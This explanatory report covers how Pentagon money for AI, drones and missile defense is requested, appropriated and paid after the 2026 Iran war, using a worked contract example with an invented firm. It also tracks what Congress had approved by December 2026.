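# Defense AI spending and contracts after the 2026 Iran war

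## What happened in the war, and how does Pentagon money reach a company?

The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, buys several forms of artificial intelligence (AI): software that sorts intelligence and helps staffs plan attacks, language models like those behind ChatGPT, and autonomous drones, boats and vehicles, which carry out part of a task without a person steering them. In 2026 the United States fought a 38-day air war against Iran with the help of such software. The same year, the administration asked Congress for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, with a large share for AI and autonomous weapons. By October, analysts were writing that the defense money had gone to newer suppliers: Palantir, which makes data-analysis software; SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and builders of autonomous weapons such as Anduril.

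Saying that money has "gone to" a company can mean that it was requested, counted in a contract's stated value, or paid. A president can request money that Congress never provides, and the Pentagon can sign a contract "worth" a billion dollars and end up paying a tenth of that. This section briefly describes the war, which led to its own funding request, and then explains in more detail how the Pentagon pays for things.

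### The war

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February 2026, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Israel attacked at the same time and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones at Israel, the Gulf states and bases that housed US troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Iran also attacked merchant ships, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, nearly stopped.

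Over the 38 days US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Some 4,000 of them were "dynamic" targets, which appear only once aircraft are already in the air. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave these totals at a briefing on 8 April that the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) records. (The administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.)

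AI software helped plan the strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation used Palantir's Maven Smart System "across the entire battle space" (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines intelligence from many sources, and that staffs used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

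The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 3,636 Iranians dead by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians. Klare reports that a US missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people. By mid-September, 18 American service members had died.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said at the April briefing that the campaign had met every objective and that Iran's missile program was "functionally destroyed". But press reports in May, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, cited people familiar with intelligence assessments who said Iran still had as much as 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its prewar missiles. Later events seem to fit the May reports better, since Iran was still firing missiles at American warships in September.

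The 38 days ended with a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, which Caine called "a pause". President Donald Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports from 13 April and extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. On 1 May the White House asserted that the hostilities "have terminated", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* (2026). But six days later the two sides traded fire near the strait.

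On 17 June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum declaring a permanent end to military operations and allowing 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The United States lifted the blockade the next day. But Iran attacked merchant ships using a new route close to Oman, and the United States struck Iran on 26 June and much more heavily on 7 July. Trump declared the memorandum "over" on 8 July, and the blockade returned on 14 July. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal, and in early September the fighting again came close to its mid-July level.

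Fighting continued into December, at a lower level than in the spring. At the end of November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled and reported that US forces had destroyed an Iranian sea drone before it could lay mines. On 4 December an American aircraft mistakenly brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary assessment reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that a day later Iran's foreign minister said diplomacy remained possible, while the naval commander of its Revolutionary Guards insisted that the strait was closed, with five or six ships a day passing, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war.

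Trump has not yet decided whether to resume major strikes. He had suggested that the question could come to a head after the November midterm elections, but on 19 November he put it off again, saying in an interview, "I'll talk to you about it after the beginning of the year" (Holland, 2026, *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year*). The war that prompted a request for extra money is therefore not over, and its cost, about $38 billion by August, is still growing.

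### From a request to an appropriation

The government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, and the president sends Congress a budget request months earlier. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration sent the outline on 3 April and the detail on 21 April, in spreadsheets with a line for each program. Each line shows what the administration would like to buy but doesn't provide any money for it.

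Congress then works on two kinds of law, which news stories often confuse. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy, permits programs and attaches conditions to them, but it provides no funds. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, says the act only "implies a level of funding". The funds come from appropriations acts, mainly the defense appropriations bill, while a separate bill funds military construction. A headline announcing that the House has "passed a $1.15 trillion defense bill" doesn't make clear which kind of bill passed.

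Money from the yearly appropriations acts is discretionary funding. These acts normally need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so in practice they need some votes from the minority party.

Mandatory funding, such as the money for Social Security pensions, comes from laws other than the yearly appropriations acts. Defense has traditionally relied on the yearly acts, but for 2027 the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and another $350 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's analysis of the weapons budget. The Pentagon proposed that Congress provide the $350 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget measures. Both chambers first agree on a budget resolution, which sets totals and instructs committees to draft legislation to match. The Senate can then pass that legislation with a simple majority, so a united majority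 party doesn't need the other party's votes.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, explained the split request in April by saying that the mandatory part was for "one-time" increases and gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". According to CSIS, the White House budget office spoke more bluntly of separating "Republican priorities from Democrat waste". Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, was unconvinced and told Air Force officials to put their priority needs in the base budget or the supplemental.

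Calvert's advice looks sound for suppliers. If members of the majority cannot agree, the mandatory money will not arrive, and the Pentagon requested nearly all of the funding for some programs as mandatory money, including its Drone Dominance initiative and the Golden Dome missile defense system. Reconciliation money is also harder to trace. The 2025 reconciliation law gave defense about $157 billion, which the Pentagon may commit up to fiscal year 2029. Congress assigned that money to broad purposes and particular weapons instead of the usual accounts, and it published no explanatory statement linking the amounts to budget lines, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

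Congress usually misses its funding deadline. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 either in a government shutdown or under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending at the previous year's level. Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon cannot start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception. This favors companies whose products the Pentagon already buys, because last year's funding continues, while a company waiting for its first large order has to keep waiting. A continuing resolution also extends only what had discretionary funding the year before, so a program funded entirely through reconciliation gets no money from it.

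In wartime, the Pentagon can also get money through a supplemental, a request for extra funds outside the yearly budget cycle. The White House sent Congress one in June 2026, mainly for Operation Epic Fury. Supplementals tend to include unrelated items, and CSIS found some in this one that seemed to have no direct connection with the war. Congress must pass a supplemental before the Pentagon gets any money from it, and that normally takes the same 60 votes in the Senate.

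### Which account pays

An appropriation comes divided into accounts, and officials cannot freely move money between them. Three matter for AI.

Procurement money buys finished equipment, such as a missile or a batch of drones, and the Pentagon generally has three years to commit it. Research, development, test and evaluation money pays for designing and testing equipment that is not ready to buy in quantity, and can be committed for two years. Operations and maintenance money pays for training, fuel and repairs, and can usually be committed for one year. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, including both discretionary and mandatory funding.

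Software doesn't fit this scheme well. A drone with an AI pilot is equipment, but a yearly subscription to a planning program is more like a fuel bill, and the Pentagon pays for most such subscriptions from its operations and maintenance account. Lists of weapon programs, including the Congressional Research Service's, generally omit that account. Anyone who adds up the "AI" lines in the procurement and research budgets will therefore count the drones but miss much of the software.

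### From an appropriation to a payment

Once Congress has appropriated money, the White House budget office releases it to the Pentagon in portions, and the Pentagon passes it down to the offices that buy things. A contracting officer can then make an obligation, which is a binding commitment to pay a stated sum. Federal law forbids officials from obligating money that Congress has not provided. The company delivers, sends an invoice and receives payment, sometimes years after the obligation. If the government cancels an order, it can reduce the obligation by the amount it no longer owes.

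The Pentagon can sign a billion-dollar contract before Congress has voted a billion dollars for it by using an indefinite-delivery contract, which settles terms with a supplier now and leaves the orders for later. The contract has a ceiling, which is the most the government may ever order, and a guaranteed minimum, which can be tiny. The government is obliged to pay only for the minimum and the orders it actually places. Sometimes dozens of companies share a single ceiling and compete for each order, and each can announce that it has won a place on a contract worth billions.

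An enterprise agreement applies a similar idea to a whole organization. The Army, for example, may have bought one company's software through many separate contracts, each with its own prices. The agreement replaces them with a single price list from which any Army office can order, using its own budget. It also usually has a ceiling. Some of the spending under the agreement replaces spending under the old contracts, so not all of it is new business for the company.

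For prototypes, the Pentagon often uses an "other transaction" agreement, so called because the statute allows transactions "other than" ordinary contracts and grants. Most federal purchasing rules do not apply to these agreements, so they are faster to sign and less daunting for a company that has never sold to the government. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it may award a production deal without a second competition. A small prototype agreement can therefore lead to a large order that rivals may have no chance to bid on.

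People in the industry also talk about becoming a "program of record", which means having a continuing line in the budget and a plan for the years ahead. This is separate from winning a contract. The program's managers begin each budget cycle with money already planned for it. A trial has no such line, so many prototypes work well but are dropped because nobody budgeted to buy them.

### A worked example

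Tarn Hill Systems is an invented firm that sells small drones and the software that plans their flights. The Army awards it a five-year indefinite-delivery contract with a ceiling of $1 billion and a guaranteed minimum of $1 million.

In the first year the Army orders a one-year software subscription for $50 million, using operations and maintenance money. It also orders 700 drones at $100,000 each, or $70 million, using procurement money. The Army has now obligated $120 million. By the end of the year Tarn Hill has supplied the full subscription and 200 of the drones, and the Army has paid it $50 million for the subscription and $20 million for the drones, a total of $70 million.

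| Figure | What it measures | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Ceiling: the most the Army may order in five years | Tarn Hill's press release, and most headlines |
| $120 million | Obligations: what the Army has bound itself to pay | A budget analyst using federal spending records |
| $70 million | Payments: cash that has reached the firm | Tarn Hill's cash-flow statement |

All three figures are correct, and the largest is 14 times the smallest. The press release will probably say "up to" $1 billion, but people often drop those words when they repeat the figure. The analyst's $120 million is the best public measure of money going to a company, but the Pentagon's entries in the public spending database appear about three months late, and classified contracts do not appear there.

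Tarn Hill records revenue when it delivers drones, not when the Army pays for them. If it had delivered another 100 drones in the last week of the year and the Army had not yet paid for them, the firm would report revenue of $80 million and cash receipts of $70 million. It would report drones ordered but not yet delivered as backlog. Tarn Hill has no claim to the $880 million in orders that the Army has not placed, and Congress may not have appropriated the money for them.

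If the next fiscal year opens under a continuing resolution, the Army can renew the software subscription because it had discretionary money for that the year before. It cannot raise drone production from 700 a year to 2,000 unless Congress grants an exception. If reconciliation money had paid for the first 700 drones, the continuing resolution would provide no money for drones, and the Army could order more only with whatever reconciliation money it had left.

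## What is in the $1.5 trillion request, and how much of it is for AI?

The $1.5 trillion request for fiscal year 2027 consists of about $1.15 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion that would come through reconciliation.

Many official documents give $1.45 trillion instead, because they count only the Pentagon. The federal budget's "national defense" category also covers nuclear warheads, which the Energy Department builds, and some smaller programs at other agencies. These account for about $50 billion of the discretionary funding. Other sources round the Pentagon's total up to $1.5 trillion. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, describes a $1.5 trillion request for the Pentagon and then splits it into $1.1 trillion and $350 billion, which add up to $1.45 trillion.

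The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the Pentagon's main summary of the request, compares it with the two years before:

| Pentagon funding, $ billions | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 |
| Mandatory (reconciliation) | 1.8 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
| Supplemental | 11.8 | none | none |
| Total | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |

The $1.5 trillion request is 44% higher than the 2026 total and 68% higher than the 2025 total. Without the reconciliation money, the increase over 2026 is 28%, still very large for one year. Procurement and research would take 52% of the money, compared with about 40% in 2024 and 43% in 1984, during Ronald Reagan's military buildup.

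Under the administration's plan, the total falls to about $1.23 trillion in 2028. The Pentagon presents the $350 billion as a one-time increase, so the plan does not repeat it.

The $350 billion reconciliation request may not be a one-time increase. The administration also requested $113.3 billion through reconciliation the year before, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025), and the new request is about three times as large. In *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office treated the earlier money as a one-year increase but warned that lasting costs would be higher than it projected if funding stayed at the 2026 level. Some of the new items also look like yearly expenses. The $350 billion includes $4.3 billion for the staff, exercises and upkeep that drone units need, and the data centers it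 would fund will need electricity and replacement processors long after 2027.

### The official case for it

President Trump set the size of the request on 7 January 2026, seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran, when he announced that the 2027 military budget "should not be $1 Trillion Dollars, but rather $1.5 Trillion Dollars", citing "very troubled and dangerous times". The Department of War's briefing slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), open with this statement.

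In written testimony to Senate appropriators, Hegseth argued that the money would reverse "four years of underinvestment and mismanagement" under President Joe Biden, and that the military faced "an increasingly complex threat environment across multiple theaters". He listed Golden Dome, shipbuilding, aviation and drones among the president's priorities.

The Pentagon makes its case for AI mostly in the budget documents. Its stated aim is "continued American dominance in AI-enabled warfare", and it wants to become an "AI-first" organization. To win what it calls the "AI arms race", it plans to replace scattered projects with a single national security effort built on government-owned supercomputers. The budget slides describe drones as the "biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", and the Pentagon cites lessons from recent conflicts as its reason for buying small, cheap attack drones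 in large numbers.

In a December 2025 speech quoted in the Department of War's summary, Defense Secretary Hegseth also called for a move away from a "prime contractor-dominated, low-competition defense industrial base". Of the arguments for the request, this one most directly favors newer companies, but it is not a reason for a budget of $1.5 trillion instead of, say, $1.2 trillion.

Critics say that nobody derived the total from military needs. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Without a Strategy* called it "a budget-driven budget" and said the target was set at 5% of the previous year's gross domestic product and given to the Pentagon late in the process. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's testimony to lawmakers in May supports the point about timing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*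 reports him saying that the Air Force decided to cut the E-7 radar plane when officials were still planning for a Pentagon budget of $890 billion. The larger budget then gave the service "enough flexibility" to bring the plane back.

The request grew by more than $500 billion after at least some of the planning had been done, which may help explain why the Pentagon has published so little about some of the largest additions.

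Not all supporters of the request stress AI. *President Trump's FY 2027 Defense Budget Request*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the plan for focusing on ships, planes and munitions to deter China.

### Computing and AI software

The Pentagon's own figure for AI is $58.5 billion, or 4% of its $1.45 trillion request. The $58.5 billion also covers Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a long-running effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services.

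Nearly four-fifths of it, $46 billion, is for computing. The Pentagon calls this item the "AI Arsenal" in one document and "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in another. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, it would pay for secure data centers, supercomputers and graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models). The government would own much of this equipment, but some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate. The plan also includes regional computing centers near military commands abroad and small data centers in shipping containers that could travel with troops.

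The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which lists what the $350 billion would buy, argues that the AI Arsenal would be more efficient than the current practice, in which different parts of the Pentagon buy their own clusters of processors as they need them. The department calls this practice wasteful and "fiscally unsustainable". Buying centrally could well be cheaper, but that doesn't show that the Pentagon needs $46 billion of computing. The single paragraph about the AI Arsenal gives no number of processors or data centers, although the same document specifies that $15 million will buy exactly 10 Precision Strike Missiles.

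All $46 billion is in the reconciliation part of the request. The program is new. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the procurement tables show no money for it in 2025 or 2026.

The rest of the $58.5 billion is for software and research:

- $6.8 billion to put AI that the Pentagon has developed or bought into weapons, sensors and office systems
- $2.3 billion for Maven, Palantir's planning software, and the Joint Fires Network, which passes targeting information between the services
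- $2.2 billion for research on new AI methods

These amounts and the AI Arsenal add up to $57.3 billion, and the Pentagon's summary does not itemize the remaining $1.2 billion.

Maven's share of the budget is therefore small compared with its role in the war. The Pentagon combines Maven and the Joint Fires Network in a single figure, so the summary doesn't show how much is for Maven alone, and it gives no 2026 amount for comparison. Unlike the AI Arsenal, Maven is not among the programs that the Pentagon lists for reconciliation, so its money appears to be in the discretionary part of the request, which Congress is much more likely to approve.

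The reconciliation half also includes two smaller AI items. One is $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified. The other is $500 million for "pace-setting projects", which would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

### Drones and defenses against them

The largest line item for autonomous systems is $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. The Congressional Research Service lists the same money under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that would spend it. DAWG would also receive $1 billion in discretionary funding, for a total of $54.6 billion. DAWG replaces Replicator, an earlier program for buying large numbers of drones.

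DAWG had about $225 million in 2026, according to fedfm's *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, an unofficial budget site. If that figure is right, the request would increase DAWG's funding more than 240-fold.

The comparison is misleading because the Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year" investment. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the money is meant to last five years. Harrison said the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion now and "not really change their plan at all". An even split over five years would be about $11 billion a year, which is still roughly 50 times the new office's 2026 amount. The $46 billion for the AI Arsenal is also a multi-year sum.

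Less than a third of the Drone Dominance money is for buying drones, boats and ground vehicles:

| Part of Drone Dominance | $ billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of autonomous systems | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defenses against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | 4.5 | 8% |
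| Personnel, training and upkeep | 4.3 | 8% |

Software and control systems, the part closest to AI in the ordinary sense, get 8%. A company that makes interceptors or rents out warehouses might gain more from this "autonomy" line than one that writes software for autonomous drones.

The Pentagon is also requesting money for drones outside DAWG. In total, it counts $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, of which $39.2 billion is part of Drone Dominance. The other programs include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside fighters ($2.6 billion), and the Navy's MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft ($1.75 billion). The Pentagon is requesting $20.6 billion for defenses against drones, of which $14.4 billion is in Drone Dominance.

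That makes $74.6 billion for drones and defenses against them. The request triples the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov.

Some of this money is easy to count twice. The Pentagon's summary lists $20.6 billion as the total for defenses against drones, including $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance. The briefing slides label the same $20.6 billion as money for "other" autonomous systems, on top of the $53.6 billion. Both versions lead to a total a little above $74 billion, but anyone who combines the summary's description with the slides' addition will count the $14.4 billion twice.

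Adding the $58.5 billion for AI gives about $133 billion for AI, drones and defenses against drones, or 9% of the Pentagon's request. The true total could be somewhat lower, because the AI figure includes software for military vehicles and aircraft that the drone figure may also include. For comparison, the Pentagon requested $102.2 billion for aircraft and $87.2 billion for ships. About three-quarters of the $133 billion depends on reconciliation, compared with 24% of the whole request.

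### Golden Dome

The Pentagon wants $17.9 billion in 2027 for the Golden Dome missile defense system, which has its own section in the request. The money would pay for satellites that track missiles, interceptors based in space and on the ground, and a command system to connect them. The command system will need software to combine tracks from many sensors within minutes, but the Pentagon lists Golden Dome separately from its AI spending.

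Reconciliation would provide $17.5 billion of the $17.9 billion, or 98%, and the yearly appropriations bills would provide the other $0.4 billion. CSIS calculates a slightly lower reconciliation share, 96%, because it counts only the $17.1 billion for the main Golden Dome fund. The Pentagon requested another $407 million in reconciliation money for related construction, including a long-range radar site.

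| Line, $ billions | Reconciliation | Discretionary | Share from reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | 46.0 | 0 | 100% |
| DAWG | 53.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Golden Dome | 17.5 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Maven and Joint Fires Network | 0 (apparently) | 2.3 | 0% |
| Whole Pentagon request | 350.0 | 1,100.0 | 24% |

The administration put almost all the funding for its largest new technology programs in the reconciliation part of the request, which was less certain to pass. Harrison said "it's not as if reconciliation was a bunch of lower priority items". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in June that if the reconciliation money didn't come, the department might have to give up some "exquisite weapons and systems" to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

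CSIS classes 29% of the $350 billion reconciliation request as "next-generation technology and autonomy". That is $102.5 billion, for Drone Dominance, the AI Arsenal and the two smaller AI items. Golden Dome is another 5%, so about a third of the request is for AI, autonomy and missile defense. The largest section, at $113.1 billion, is for the defense industrial base, including mining and processing critical minerals. Another $36 billion is mainly for barracks, family housing and other facilities.

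### Why there is no single figure for AI

The Pentagon's $58.5 billion and CSIS's $103 billion come from the same budget request but cover different parts of it. The Pentagon's figure covers AI in both halves of the request but leaves out most spending on drones. The CSIS figure includes drones and drone defenses but covers only the reconciliation half, so it leaves out Maven. Neither figure is wrong, but it would be a mistake to quote either one as "the AI budget", and adding them together would double-count the items they share, mainly the $46 billion AI Arsenal.

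Published figures for the AI Arsenal program differ because they count different parts of its budget. The Pentagon puts the total at $46 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion because it counts only procurement and research money. The other $16.5 billion must be in accounts it leaves out, such as operations or construction. Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion because it looked only at the procurement tables.

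Comparisons with earlier years have the same problem. Spending on AI and autonomy has clearly risen by a large multiple, but the evidence isn't precise enough to call the increase tenfold. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, its first dedicated budget line for the two, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Of that, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. The $133 billion for 2027 is about ten times the 2026 request. But if $74 billion is triple the 2026 level for drones and drone defenses, that level was about $25 billion, nearly twice the request for AI and autonomy together. The two 2026 figures can't be based on the same definition. Congress may also have provided more than the Pentagon requested.

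AI is also part of many weapons that the budget lists under other names. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft needs AI to fly without a pilot, but its $2.6 billion also pays for engines, airframes and tests. Budget lines seldom separate the software from the rest of the aircraft, so an analyst has to count either all of the money as AI spending, which overstates the total, or none of it, which leaves out one of the military's most ambitious uses of AI. The Pentagon's own categories also overlap, with uncrewed aircraft counted under both air power and autonomous systems.

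Some details of the request are also classified. The Pentagon has not publicly described what the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence would buy, and it keeps further details of Drone Dominance and Golden Dome secret. About 70% of the $350 billion would go to defense-wide accounts managed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force. These accounts would hold all the reconciliation money for AI, autonomy and Golden Dome. CSIS notes that the public documents also contain little about how the office would use the accounts, which gives it a lot of flexibility and makes congressional oversight harder.

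Published counts of AI contracts are even further apart than figures based on budget lines. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, from the think tank Brookings, found 1,743 new federal contracts that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. The Defense Department accounted for $90 billion, compared with $197 million for the Commerce Department and $138 million for Health and Human Services, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market research service GovWin, found only $5.6 billion in AI contracts across the whole federal government over three years.

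The larger figure is 16 times the smaller one. The periods differ, and AI buying grew quickly after 2024, but the main reason is probably that the two figures measure different things, as in the Tarn Hill example. GovWin counted obligations. Brookings describes its $90 billion as "spending", but Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports the total from the same research as $91.8 billion in potential contract value, which includes orders that agencies may never place. A few agreements with very high ceilings can make up most of such a total.

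A keyword search also depends on how contracting officers write their descriptions. It can miss a contract for drones that steer themselves if the description doesn't mention AI, and it can count the full value of a large office-software contract that mentions AI once. Agencies have no standard way to report AI spending that would correct for this. SCSP (2024), a research group that studies technology and national security, had the same difficulty when it tried to add up five years of federal AI research funding, and it found that continuing resolutions made the money even harder to track.

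## What has Congress approved?

As of 7 December 2026, more than two months into fiscal year 2027, Congress had not passed a full-year budget for the Pentagon. The department was running on a continuing resolution that held spending at the 2026 level and was due to expire on 11 December, so none of the large increases for AI and autonomy had become law.

Lawmakers have still acted on the request in committee bills, a policy act and two budget resolutions. Their choices show which AI programs have support outside the administration, and how much.

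### The regular bills

The House acted first, passing the military construction funding bill in May at about $9 billion less than the administration wanted. In June, its Appropriations Committee approved the main defense appropriations bill at $1.072 trillion, almost exactly the amount requested. The committee gave DAWG, the Pentagon's office for autonomous systems, the full $1 billion in discretionary money requested for it, and put $1.4 billion into a task force that defends against drones.

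But $1 billion is less than 2% of what the administration wanted for DAWG, because the rest was in the $350 billion reconciliation request. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) noted in August that the committees' bills did not address that request.

Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee also objected to the regular budget, complaining that Republicans were adding $234 billion to the defense bill while cutting domestic programs by almost $13 billion.

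The authorization act sets policy but provides no funds. The House narrowly passed its $1.15 trillion version in July, by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a $1.14 trillion version in June. The totals look different mainly because about $12 billion of defense spending is outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction. Neither total includes the $350 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

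The Senate version would create a combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Combatant commands are the military's top operational headquarters, like the one that ran Operation Epic Fury, so drones would have a very senior advocate in later budgets. The bill would also prohibit defense contractors from buying back shares or paying dividends.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to take up the bill, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. According to CSIS, Democrats blocked it because they opposed the Iran war and because the administration wanted a much larger defense budget alongside cuts to other programs. The vote did not directly reduce the Pentagon's funding, but appropriations bills also need 60 votes, so it was an early sign that a $1.1 trillion budget lacked the votes to pass.

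With no appropriations bill close to passage, both chambers passed stopgap funding bills. The House bill, passed on 21 July, ran to 4 December, and the Senate bill, passed on 8 August, ran to 11 December. The House accepted the Senate's date on 1 September, as reported in Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

The stopgap affects each AI program differently:

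- The AI Arsenal, the plan for computing, is a new program, so the Pentagon cannot start it with stopgap funds.
- DAWG can continue, but at about its 2026 level. If the unofficial figure of $225 million is right, that is a small fraction of even the $1 billion in the House bill.
- Golden Dome gets no renewal of whatever earlier funding came through reconciliation. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the program, warned that development could not go further without 2027 funding.
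- Maven and similar software can carry on if they had discretionary funding in 2026, although a command that wants to buy much more of it has no larger budget to draw on.

The Pentagon can also draw on the 2025 reconciliation law. Almost a year after it passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's $157 billion in defense money, leaving roughly $78 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A drone maker may therefore receive a large order during the stopgap, but the money would come from what Congress approved in 2025, before the war.

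### The war's own bill

The Pentagon's estimates of the war's cost rose through the summer. In May, Jules Hurst told House appropriators that the war had cost $29 billion, a figure the department admitted was incomplete. CSIS then estimated the extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. On 21 July, two weeks after heavy strikes resumed, Hegseth gave senators a figure of $37.5 billion. These figures are reasonably consistent, given that the fighting hadn't stopped.

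The administration started the war without asking Congress, but it needed Congress to fund it. On 23 June the Senate for the first time approved a war powers resolution intended to block military action against Iran, according to WTOP News' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). The White House sent Congress its supplemental funding request the next day.

The request totaled $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. About $17.3 billion would cover operations, training and readiness accounts, and lost or damaged equipment. Another $21 billion would buy munitions faster and expand the factories that make them. These come to about $38 billion, close to Hegseth's figure for the war, which suggests that well over a third of the Pentagon's share of the request was for something else.

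Hegseth's testimony listed almost $12 billion of the rest for drones, satellites that track targets, advanced computing and other priorities. The item closest to AI was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The request didn't detail what this would buy, so lawmakers couldn't tell whether all of it would go to protecting networks or most of it to drones.

Supporters of the supplemental pointed to weapons stockpiles. US forces had used interceptors and missiles quickly while defending bases in the Gulf, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost*, December 2026). Democratic senators asked why the Pentagon needed more money when so much of its 2025 reconciliation funding was uncommitted. That objection is fair for drones and computing but weaker for fuel and repairs, because Congress had assigned the 2025 money to other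 purposes.

The supplemental never had a clear route to 60 votes, so Republicans tried to pay for most of it through reconciliation instead.

### How $350 billion became $60 billion

The reconciliation request was in trouble early on. In April Republicans passed a budget resolution for 2026, and in June they used it to provide $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security, none of it for defense. Another reconciliation bill would require a new budget resolution and nearly unanimous Republican votes again, a few months before an election.

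In June, Senate appropriators, including Republicans, warned about a plan that made funding for shipbuilding, munitions and Golden Dome depend on a party-line bill (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*).

On 22 July the House adopted a budget resolution by 216 votes to 214, with every Democrat opposed. It allowed for $95 billion: $60 billion for defense, $13 billion for intelligence, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for stricter voter identification. Some conservatives were wary because it included no spending cuts to offset the cost, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026). The Senate drafted a resolution with the same $60 billion for defense, then postponed the vote until after the August recess.

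Republicans meant the $60 billion mostly for the priorities in the supplemental, rather than as the first 17% of the $350 billion. It was slightly less than the $67.1 billion the supplemental sought for the Pentagon. Even if it had passed, the AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance would probably have received little of what the April budget asked for.

Republicans could not agree on the amount. Defense hawks thought $60 billion was too low, while budget hawks disliked adding any of it to the debt. Other senators opposed the voter identification measures or feared the effect on the midterms. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was skeptical throughout.

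In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He said a reconciliation bill, if one was still possible, would have to be smaller and focus on the Pentagon's costs from operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

### Did the war drain the software budget?

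Until Congress reimburses the Pentagon for the war's costs, the Pentagon has to cover them. Many come out of the operations and maintenance account, which also pays for most AI software.

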